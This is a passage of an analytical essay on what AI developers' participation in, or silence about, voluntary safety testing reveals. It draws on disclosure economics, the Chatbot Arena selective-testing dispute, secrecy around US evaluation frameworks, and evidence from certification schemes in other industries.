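Published statistics would be easier to provide than feedback on every decision, and Jin and colleagues tested those too. After the 45 rounds, they showed some players how often senders had reported each number, then had them play five more rounds. In the first version of the paper, from April 2015, this raised the share of 2s that senders reported from 46% to 74%, a result based on 34 people. In the revision, 120 people who had played without feedback saw the same kind of statistics. Their guesses about silent senders hardly changed, from 2.13 to 2.17, and the share of 2s that senders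 reported fell from 62% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The later test is probably the better guide. It had more people, and it compared their behaviour with the five rounds just before they saw the statistics. The first version used the average of the previous 40 rounds, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from practice. The journal version, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), concludes that many receivers are too trusting "in the absence of repeated feedback".

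In *Naivety about hidden information*, Montero and Sheth (2019) tried two other remedies in a similar experiment. They let pairs of receivers discuss their guesses for up to a minute, and in a separate version presented the game as a restaurant owner deciding whether to display a hygiene rating. Neither made receivers significantly more sceptical. Some senders also made mistakes. Those with middling numbers would have earned more by reporting them more often.

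We can't tell from these experiments how far professional evaluators would overrate a silent AI developer. Most of the players in the 2018 revision were undergraduates, and Jin and colleagues caution against applying the size of the effect to real markets. But observers of AI companies are more like the players who got no feedback, since they seldom learn how safe a silent developer was, and when they do, it is often because something has gone wrong.

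### Which assumptions fail for AI safety tests

Outside testing costs money, and few small developers could afford a search like the one Anthropic made after its partner's tests went wrong. Staying out is therefore weaker evidence of a problem, particularly for a small company. Cost is less of an excuse for ignoring a short questionnaire.

Many developers also have no result to show, perhaps only because nobody invited them to take the test. But observers can be fairly sure that a large developer that routinely tests its own models has some relevant results. A developer that really has none may have chosen not to look for any. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 model by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand to see it.

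Unraveling also assumes that a developer knows its score when it decides whether to reveal it. But a developer usually has to agree to outside pre-release testing before it knows the result, so refusing a test is weaker evidence of a bad score than withholding a known result.

When observers can't check a developer's claims, as with most survey answers, they can infer much less from silence. Grossman shows that a warranty can replace a checkable claim if both sides can observe whether the product breaks down. A seller who refuses to offer a full warranty then arouses the same suspicion as one who stays silent. But in the simplest version of his model, buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown, while the harm an AI model does depends partly on who uses it.

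People may also disagree about what a good result is. In *Private disclosure*, de Meza (1984) finds that a seller may reveal too little if buyers don't all rank products the same way. A high score on a hacking test could attract a customer that wants help defending its network but alarm a regulator. A developer that withholds its score on such a test could be hiding either a high score or a low one, so observers can't assume the worst.

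A developer with a strong reputation could be staying out because it has no need to prove itself (countersignalling), but this explanation works only if the reputation rests on evidence about the risk being tested. Customers can learn how useful a model is by using it, and they may notice some of its faults, but they are unlikely to find out whether it would help someone make a weapon. Even an excellent reputation for ordinary reliability is therefore a poor reason to assume that a developer would pass a weapons test it chose not to take.

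In all of these cases, silence is less bad news than the theorem implies. But observers can also mistakenly be too lenient. Because CAISI doesn't list the models it has tested, a developer can withhold a dangerous model without hurting its own reputation. Even when observers notice, the experiments suggest that they will rate silent developers too highly. Still, they shouldn't assume the worst. Receivers without feedback would have done best to lower their guesses from about 2.25 to near 1.75, not all the way to 1.

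A developer's history can help an observer decide how much to infer from its silence. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 model by Grubb in which a firm withholds even good news, because disclosing it now would make silence harder to explain later. A developer that has always taken part has shown that it is able to and that evaluators want to test its models. So when Anthropic bypassed AISI for the first time, observers had more reason to ask why than they would have had with a company that had never worked with the institute.

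## Who chooses the test, and who sees the result?

A developer that agrees to outside testing can still choose which test to take, which version of the model to hand over and how much access to give. It may also decide whether testing happens before or after release, and which results to publish. It can use each of these choices to make the results look better without lying.

In the earlier example, an unsafe developer had a 60% chance of a damaging finding. Suppose a developer has three versions of its model tested in private, with independent results, and publishes only a clean one. The chance that at least one version comes back clean is 78% for the unsafe developer and 99.9% for a safe one. A clean result from a single test raised the probability that a developer was safe from 50% to 69%. A clean result picked from three looks the same in the published report but raises that probability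 only to 56%.

The version a developer submits may not be the one people use. In 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, later said that Meta had customised this version to appeal to voters and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly downloadable version.

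A developer can also limit how deep the access goes and when it starts. By default, OpenAI gives testers models it intends to release. It offers deeper access when an evaluation requires it, but doesn't say who decides whether it does. Google gave AISI access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it, when the institute's findings could no longer affect the launch.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

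A duty to publish every result could address selective publication, but a firm may respond by not testing, as in the model mentioned earlier from Matthews and Postlewaite's *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1984).

Suppose a model is equally likely to score 80 or 40 on a safety test, and even the developer doesn't know which score it would get. The test costs the developer 5, in the same units as observers' ratings. If the law makes every developer that tests publish its score, observers know that a silent developer hasn't tested, and rate it at the average, 60. Testing would also bring the developer a rating of 60 on average, but would cost 5, so the developer doesn't test.

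Now suppose that publishing is voluntary and observers can't tell whether a silent developer has tested. If they assume it hasn't, they rate it at 60. A developer can then test, publish an 80 and hide a 40, for an average of 70, or 65 after the cost of the test. But every developer has the same reason to test, so observers come to assume that silent ones are hiding a 40 and rate them at 40. Each developer now averages 55 after the cost, and skipping the test would leave it worse off, with a rating of 40.

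All this testing has cost money without raising the average rating. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that society does better if sellers have to disclose. He distinguishes information that only reveals a product's quality early from information that someone can use to improve the product. If a developer that found a rating of 40 could fix the model for 10 and publish an 80, testing would leave it with 70 on average, and it would test even with a duty to publish. If the fix cost 38, testing would leave it with 56, and it would prefer not to test. This calculation leaves out any harm the unfixed model might do to people who aren't customers.

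In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) are less sure that a duty to disclose is best. Firms learn more about the risks of their products when they can keep bad news to themselves, so voluntary disclosure could leave society better off. Whether disclosure is mandatory or voluntary makes no difference if firms have to pay for all the harm their products do, since customers then don't need to know the risk.

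Shavell's result also assumes that sellers and buyers start with the same information. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome. AI developers usually know more because they have built the model and used it in-house. So when a developer that must publish its results says it has none, observers should ask whether it had reason to avoid getting any, especially if the test is cheap.

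### Which test would a developer pick?

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) study a seller who chooses both the test and whether to show the result. The seller chooses the test in private, and observers learn which one it took only if it publishes the result. As in Dye's model, a seller with a bad result can pretend to have none, here because any test may fail to produce a result, for example by not finishing in time.

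Suppose a developer's true score is equally likely to be 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, the developer doesn't know its score, and half of all tests produce no result to show. The table gives the ratings once observers have correctly guessed which test developers take. The last column is the average squared gap between ratings and true scores across all developers, so a lower number means more accurate ratings.

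| Test | Rating for a published result | Rating for silence | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark of 40 | 70 | 53.3 | 733 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 80 | 51.4 | 629 |
| Pass mark of 80 | 90 | 52.5 | 575 |
| Pass mark of 100 | 100 | 55.6 | 622 |
| Exact score | 60, 80 or 100 | 51.4 | 549 |

If observers expect a pass mark of 100, they rate silence at 55.6, and a developer's average rating is 60. If the developer secretly switches to the test with a pass mark of 60, it has a 30% chance of a pass to publish, which observers rate at 80. The rest of the time it stays silent and still gets 55.6, because nobody knows that it switched. Its average rating rises to about 63.

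Observers eventually work out that developers do this, and lower their rating for silence to 51.4. The average returns to 60, and no other test in the table offers a gain. DeMarzo and colleagues call the general result the minimum principle. Sellers end up with the test and the disclosure rule that make silence worth the least. Each seller is only looking for a test that beats the one observers expect, not trying to make silence look bad.

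Silence has the same value under the exact test and the pass mark of 60 because a developer hides the same scores, 20 and 40, in both cases. The developer gains nothing on average from letting observers distinguish a 60 from a 100, so it will choose a pass/fail test if that is cheaper or more likely to finish on time. A company's statement that its model fell below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result, since readers can't tell a narrow pass from an easy one.

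DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers choose pass marks that are too low. With a pass mark of 60, a developer that scores 60 gets a rating of 80, which is 20 too high. If a regulator raised the minimum pass mark to 80, the same developer would get a rating of 52.5, which is only 7.5 too low. The most accurate pass mark in their model is halfway between the rating for a pass and the rating for silence, so in this example, developers that score 80 pass and those that score 60 fail.

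When testing costs some sellers more than others, a slightly higher standard has a second benefit. It makes staying untested more valuable, so fewer sellers pay to be tested, and ratings still become more accurate overall. But the standard can be set too high. In the table, a pass mark of 100 gives less accurate ratings than one of 80. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator that wants transparency may prefer a less precise test, because more sellers will take it.

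This assumes that developers know no more than observers before the test. When DeMarzo and colleagues drop that assumption, they find that sellers who expect bad news follow the minimum principle, while sellers who expect good news can distinguish themselves by choosing a harder test. An observer may therefore learn more from which test a developer took than from the fact that it took one.

The incentive to shop around also depends on secrecy. If observers could always see which test a seller had taken, even when it stayed silent, no test would raise the seller's average rating, and a seller that had to pay for testing would rather not test. A duty to publish has the same problem.

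### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena is a good example of this kind of selection, although it measures which answers people like rather than how safe a model is. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions there under anonymous labels and could choose to publish only the score they liked best. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

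Even luck can help a company that gets several tries. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputes much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies were within the margin of error. It adds that the testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company may test as many versions as the system has room for. The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains. Singh and colleagues' paper gives two inconsistent figures from its simulations, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena says the simulated spread between versions was arbitrary,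 and puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

LMArena's 11 points are the gain from luck, which new votes remove. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average, and the error would shrink as people kept voting. But if the versions really differ, the winner keeps its lead. LMArena sees no problem with this, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable for a contest over which answers people prefer. On a safety test, the best-scoring of 27 versions may be the one that suits that particular test, and the other 26 results would help readers judge whether it was. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors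 work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

Companies that frequently take part may also get better at the test itself, because they can collect the questions users type. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a fixed set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that this set has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the leaderboard.

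The operator, now called Arena, has since tightened some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A company that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Nobody can stop a test of a model that is already public. But companies can still test several versions in private and withdraw them, and the rules don't require anyone to say how many a company tried.

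### What OpenAI's testers may publish

OpenAI's right to approve what its testers publish could allow similar selection in safety testing. The contract excerpt on unreleased models makes results confidential for any version that the public can't use on the date the tester proposes to publish. If a tester finds a dangerous ability in an early version and OpenAI fixes the problem before launch, the early version never becomes public, so the finding stays confidential unless OpenAI agrees to release it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets.

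OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of this, since a fault it has fixed no longer threatens users and an unfinished product is commercially sensitive. It also doesn't always keep criticism private. After outsiders reviewed its work on gpt-oss, it published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. It also names reports on its models that outside testers published after OpenAI had reviewed them, including one by METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. Observers can't see whether OpenAI has refused permission to publish any others.

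### The secret American framework

Outsiders know even less about the framework that the Trump administration finished in August 2026. Officials discussed it on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

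Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that it wanted the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis. The government first produced 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described these as revealing the framework only "very partly". The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

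The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House. The office had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the letter. The records are the seven-page framework, dated 31 July; a draft executive order from May; and 28 messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these arguments.

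Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because developers could otherwise train their models on them. But the government is also withholding the rules for taking part. The 28 messages suggest that at least some labs used the early-access process, some before the framework was finished. The messages don't show which labs took part. They also don't show how many models were involved, because several messages could concern the same model.

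A developer can still announce that it took part. Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But a developer that withholds a model has no reason to announce that, so the public will mostly hear what developers want it to hear about the framework.

### Who controls the American evaluator?

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has also become less open. It has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. In August, Congress began asking why reports on how safely AI systems were performing had stopped. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

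Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's ties to the White House were also growing, and that a White House office had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office later withheld the framework.

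Critics fear that the White House could change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Neither report describes the White House changing a finding.

If the end of publication means that CAISSI's findings stay inside the government, a bad result harms a developer less, so agreeing to the centre's tests is weaker evidence that the developer expects to do well.

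Political control could also make the consequences of a bad result depend on a developer's relationship with the White House. A developer on good terms with the administration might expect officials to keep a damaging finding quiet, while one that has quarrelled with it might expect them to publicise the finding. Allen accuses the administration of having already retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. If developers reason this way, a careful company could decline testing because it distrusts the evaluator, while a careless one with political allies volunteers.

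## What did voluntary certification reveal in other industries?

If careful companies decline a test and careless ones volunteer, the participants are worse than average. Economists call this adverse selection. It happened in the early 2000s with the best-known scheme for certifying websites. In other industries, the better firms joined. Researchers can tell because those industries have many participants and a measure of quality that also covers the firms that stayed out, both of which AI mostly lacks.

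### When a certificate is easy to get

TRUSTe, an American certification body, charged websites up to $7,999 a year for a seal certifying their privacy practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with other sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited and tested websites. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and checked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

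The data covered about half a million popular sites, 924 of which had TRUSTe's seal. By SiteAdvisor's results, 50 of the 924 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without the seal. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

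TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' self-assessments and earned a fee for each certificate it issued. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

The seal's early members were more trustworthy. None of the 28 sites that held it in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements. The untrustworthy share of seal holders was 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which dubious sites could then benefit from by buying a certificate. He had no measurements from the earlier years, so he had to assume that the sites' trustworthiness hadn't changed since.

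TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of these findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to change something first, and that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had named as bad examples had left the programme, and that it had listed a third by mistake. Edelman replied in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two sites that left had held the seal for more than 13 months and the other for at least eight.

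If the 12% of applicants that TRUSTe rejected were all untrustworthy, then about 17% of all applicants were, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. TRUSTe would have caught most of the untrustworthy applicants, but so many applied that the sites it certified were still less trustworthy than average.

Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below its reply, offered a better defence. She wrote that Edelman's job was "to weed out the bad guys", while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A programme that takes in weak companies and reforms them would still do badly in Edelman's comparison. Testing her claim would require measurements of the same sites before and after certification, which neither side had.

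BBBOnLine's rival privacy seal was harder to get. An applicant had to belong to its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and go through a detailed evaluation. Only 3 of the seal's 287 members in the data were untrustworthy. If members had been no different from other sites, we would expect about seven, and chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. When Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, he estimated that members were more likely to be untrustworthy than other sites, but neither result was statistically significant. So we can be fairly confident that TRUSTe's members were worse than average, but not that BBBOnLine's were better. The stricter seal also stayed small. It had issued 631 certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed to new applicants.

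The American chemical industry tried a programme with even less checking. Its trade association started Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members promised to follow codes of conduct on safety and the environment. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies and found that members' environmental performance was improving no faster, and apparently more slowly. The paper concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

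In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox doubted the programme because it cost members little and nobody enforced it. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the newspaper that her firm believed in the programme's goals, but she couldn't give specifics about the firm's compliance.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires an outside auditor to certify each facility. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, compared certified and uncertified facilities in a sample of more than 3,000 in the United States. Certified facilities cut their emissions more, even after accounting for each facility's history of pollution and compliance. The "weak swords" are the standard's audits, whose results facilities don't have to publish.

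The auditors may not account for the whole difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, because the two programmes also had different members, rules and start dates. The auditors check how a facility manages its environmental effects rather than measure how much it pollutes.

### When members can leave after a bad result

In the 1990s, the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, collected standard measures of quality from American health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that cover care from a restricted network of doctors. One measure was the share of women in the right age group who had recently had a mammogram. The NCQA published an HMO's figures if the HMO agreed.

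Many health plans published their quality scores once and then stopped. McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 2002) followed 329 plans that published scores in 1997. The next year, 161 of them withdrew, and the odds of withdrawing were 3.6 times as high for plans in the lowest-scoring third as for those in the highest. Of the 292 plans that published in 1998, 67 withdrew a year later, and the odds were 5.7 times as high for the lowest third.

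The expense of collecting data could explain some of the withdrawals, but probably not most of them. Just over half of the plans that withdrew still collected their scores and sent them to the NCQA, but refused to make them public. They lost little by refusing, because at the time a plan could keep its scores private and still qualify for NCQA accreditation.

This kind of exit hides the worst plans and also distorts the published figures. If three plans score 40, 60 and 80 and the weakest stops publishing, the average rises from 60 to 70, although no plan's care has improved. Real plans differed enough for this to matter. Among those that published in 1997, the best third had fully immunised 75% of their 13-year-olds on average, and the worst third 32%.

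A plan that never published its scores is harder to judge than one that stopped, because it may never have had a bad score to hide. Plans that didn't publish performed worse on average in research by Scanlon, Swaminathan and others, according to *Study questions whether competition among HMOs will inherently improve care quality*, a 2005 US government summary. But *Incentives for Voluntary Disclosure of Quality Information in HMO Markets* (Jung, 2010) points out that a plan may also withhold its scores to avoid attracting people likely to need expensive treatment, so even a plan with excellent diabetes care could have good reason not to publish.

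American college applicants faced a similar choice after the Covid-19 pandemic, when most selective colleges made it optional to submit scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Researchers can rarely see information that people choose to withhold, but McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023), in *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, obtained both the submitted and the withheld scores of 275,920 applicants to 50 colleges for entry in autumn 2021.

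College applicants sent their scores with 44% of applications. They sent them less than half the time when the scores would have put them near the bottom of a college's existing students, and about 90% of the time when the scores would have put them at the 80th percentile or above. Among students who enrolled, those who had withheld their scores were at the 19th percentile on average, while those who had sent them were in the middle. Those who had withheld scores also did somewhat worse in their first year, when 28% had a grade average below 3.0 (a B), compared with 21% of those who had sent them.

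Students who withheld their scores therefore tended to have lower ones, but most colleges had promised not to hold withholding against applicants, and they seem largely to have kept the promise. McManus and colleagues compared admission rates among applicants whose scores were in the bottom quarter of each college's pool. At 56% of colleges, the rate was at least three percentage points higher for those who had withheld their scores. Low scorers thus had little reason to regret withholding, although the comparison didn't adjust for the rest of the application and so doesn't prove that withholding helped.

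Students also withheld scores more often when they had a good excuse. The pandemic closed test centres in some places much more than in others, and colleges couldn't tell whether an applicant who sent no score had been unable to take the test. Applicants with fairly low scores were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to send them if they came from the most disrupted areas. Dye's theory of firms that may have nothing to disclose predicts this.

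### When members choose before they know the result

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide whether to be graded publicly before they knew their result, like AI developers facing pre-release testing. The county inspects every restaurant without warning about twice a year. Starting in October 2011, before each inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade, from A to D, posted on the county's website. If the manager declined, the inspection still went ahead, and the website showed "not participating" instead of a grade.

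The county published the detailed findings whether or not a grade was posted, so anyone patient enough could work out a missing grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied about 65,000 inspections and worked out the grades for the roughly 27,500 that had none posted.

| Grade earned | Share that had agreed to post | Share of all posted grades | Share of all unposted grades |
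|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 70% | 49% |
| B | 49% | 25% | 36% |
| C or D | 30% | 5% | 14% |

For 58% of inspections, managers agreed in advance to post their grade. Their choices were still informative, probably because most had a fair idea of how clean their kitchens were. A restaurant that earned an A at one inspection had a 73% chance of earning another at the next.

But the choice didn't reveal much about whether a restaurant deserved an A. Overall, 62% of inspections ended in an A. The share was 70% when the manager had agreed to post the grade and 49% when the manager had refused. The choice was more useful for spotting bad restaurants, since a C or D was three times as common among those that refused.

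Many refusals seem to have had little to do with hygiene. Declining was the default, and Bederson and colleagues suggest that the owner may have been out when the inspector came, or staff may not have wanted to make the decision. Habit also mattered. Of the restaurants that agreed at one inspection, 81% agreed at the next, and of those that declined, 71% declined again.

### When a good record makes silence cheap

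Restaurants with no violations were an exception to the general pattern. Among restaurants that earned an A at their latest inspection, 60% of those with no violations had agreed to post, compared with 67% of those with one to three minor violations.

Bederson and colleagues think the cleanest restaurants were countersignalling. Their best evidence comes from the review website Yelp, where 67% of the A restaurants that declined to post had at least four stars out of five, compared with 49% of those that posted. Good reviews did not make B restaurants less willing to post, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that a well-reviewed restaurant doesn't need a certificate.

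They also tested Grubb's idea that a firm withholds good news to avoid setting a precedent. Restaurants already displaying an A were much more likely to post again, whereas under Grubb's idea they should have avoided the risk of another grade. However, nobody checked whether diners understood the supposed countersignal, and a diner who didn't would have seen only "not participating" next to the name of an excellent restaurant.

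College applicants with strong records behaved similarly. McManus and colleagues compared applicants whose test scores were at the 25th percentile for the college. Those with a B or B-minus average sent the score about 75% of the time, and those with an A or A-plus average only about 35%. A college that sees excellent grades and no test score will probably guess that the score was good, so the A student has more to lose by revealing a mediocre one.

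*Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores* (Chen and Jin, 2025) reproduced this behaviour in a laboratory, where the researchers could control how an unreported score was treated. In each of 50 rounds, 285 undergraduates received a public number, which stood for school grades, and a private number from 1 to 5, which stood for a test score and tended to be similar to the public one. Students chose whether to report the private number, and a computer then admitted the half with the highest totals. If a student did not report it, the computer estimated it, partly from the public number.

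In one version of the game, the computer made low guesses about students who didn't report their scores. The share of students who reported rose from 22% of those with a score of 1 to 94% of those with a 5. But among students with a score of 3, 90% of those with the lowest public number reported it, compared with 21% of those with the highest.

Overall, students with the highest public number still reported more often than the rest, because they usually had high private numbers too. A similar pattern could easily mislead an observer of AI developers. Respected developers might take part in testing more often than others, even though a respected developer with a mediocre result would have the most to gain from hiding it.

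Chen and Jin also ran a version in which the computer guessed more generously, and students reported their scores less often at every score except the highest. This helps explain a pattern in the college data. When a college's website described test scores as important, applicants at or above the 40th percentile sent theirs more than 90% of the time. When the website played scores down, even applicants in the top half sent theirs about 60% of the time. The colleges that stressed scores were also more selective, so the wording may not have caused the whole difference, but the experiment changed only the computer's guesses.

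### How competition changes the choice

Jin's 2005 study of HMOs, *Competition and disclosure incentives*, found that competition does not simply push firms to reveal their quality, even though a silent firm may lose customers to a rival that publishes. The study looked at which plans applied for NCQA accreditation, a fuller review than the published scores. By the end of 1998, 36% of plans had applied, and they covered 69% of HMO patients.

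The health plans that applied for certification tended to be larger, older and part of a chain. Applying cost $10,000 in fees and another $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation, which a large plan could spread over more patients. A small plan's decision not to apply was therefore weaker evidence of poor quality than a large plan's.

In counties with more competing plans, the first application came earlier, and it was more likely that at least one plan had applied. But on average a smaller share of plans applied, and it was less likely that all of them had. Jin attributes this to plans using accreditation to stand out. The first plan to get it gains a selling point, while the fifth only catches up with the other four and may do better by competing on price. She cautions that the number of plans in a county could reflect other local differences, so competition may not have caused the pattern.

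The Maricopa restaurants fit this account. For every 100 additional restaurants in its postal area, a restaurant was about three percentage points less likely to post its grade, though Bederson and colleagues also treat this as a correlation. If AI developers think the same way, more competition might lead the first companies to volunteer sooner without ever leading the rest to join. A sixth company to sign an American testing agreement would stand out less than OpenAI and Anthropic did as the first two.

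### What decides who joins?

| Programme | Who checked | What a poor performer risked by taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Mostly the sites themselves | Very little | Members were worse than average |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | The certifier, in detail | Rejection | Members were possibly better, but there were few of them |
| Responsible Care | Nobody outside the industry | Very little | Members improved no faster than others |
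| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Failing the audit | Members improved faster than others |
| HMO quality scores | The plans, to a common standard | A low score in public | Weak plans tended to leave |
| Maricopa grades | County inspectors | A low grade in public | Better restaurants joined more, except at the very top |
| Optional SAT scores | The testing company | A lower chance of admission | High scorers disclosed more |

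Members were most disappointing in the programmes where poor performers had least to fear, as Spence's condition implies. An outside check gives bad firms more to fear only if a bad result has consequences. For HMOs and restaurants, publicity was enough, without fines or expulsion.

The same publicity also drives weak members away, which makes membership more informative but defeats the purpose of a programme meant to improve those members. An evaluator may have to choose between offering a seal that customers can rely on and reforming the firms that most need it, as Hodge said TRUSTe was trying to do.

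Stricter entry rules probably mean better members but fewer of them, although the evidence that members are better rests on three bad websites out of 287. Competition and reputation seem able to keep good firms out of a programme that suits them, which makes a firm's absence harder to interpret but doesn't make membership a bad sign.

These programmes differ in many ways, and seven cases can't show which difference mattered most. Only Chen and Jin ran an experiment that changed a single condition and kept the rest the same.

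Subject to that caution, the White House accord currently looks most like Responsible Care. If its signatories hire the outside auditors they have promised, it will move closer to ISO 14001. American pre-release testing resembles the Maricopa inspections because the government does the testing and the developer agrees to it in advance. But Maricopa published everything it found, while the American evaluators now publish very little, so a developer with a poor model risks less from testing than a restaurant with a dirty kitchen did from inspection.

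### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI has far fewer companies to compare. Bederson and colleagues found their seven-point gap among A restaurants in data on nearly 20,000 food businesses, while only five AI developers have announced testing agreements with CAISI. Suppose someone tested models from five participants and five non-participants, and four of the participants passed but only two of the others did. If participation had nothing to do with safety, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the participants' favour about a quarter of the time. An observer can partly make up for the small number of companies by studying each one closely, which nobody could do for half a million websites.

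AI products also change faster. A restaurant's kitchen is much the same from one inspection to the next, so an old grade remains useful for a while. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about five months after announcing Mythos, and each new version may be able to do things the last one couldn't. Certifying how a company works, as ISO 14001 does, would stay useful longer, but a company can follow a good procedure and still produce a dangerous model.

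The hardest difference to overcome is that the worst harms from AI are rare. SiteAdvisor could sign up to a website and count the junk mail within a week. Suppose a careless AI developer causes a disaster once in 20 years on average, and a careful one once in 40. With five of each, the careless group would cause two or three disasters in a decade and the careful group one or two, too few to tell the groups apart. Researchers who want to know whether participants are safer must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how models behave in tests and how companies handle smaller incidents.

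## Do AI developers that take part behave more safely?

Most evidence about how safely AI developers behave comes from ratings based on what they have published or chosen to reveal, and from a few tests that outsiders ran without asking permission. Developers that take part in voluntary safety testing mostly score better, and there are three possible explanations.

Careful developers may be more willing to take part (a selection effect), testing may lead developers to improve their models, or a rating may reward developers for providing information.

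The third explanation could produce a large gap between equally safe companies. If two developers each follow 60 of the 100 practices on an index's list, and each has published evidence of only 30, both start with a score of 30. If one then documents its other 30 practices in the questionnaire, its score rises to 60 while the other developer's stays at 30.

### Did the signatories keep their promises?

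In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple signed the next year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies on them. Two people scored each item separately, and their first scores matched 76% of the time.

The scorers counted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A zero therefore means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence.

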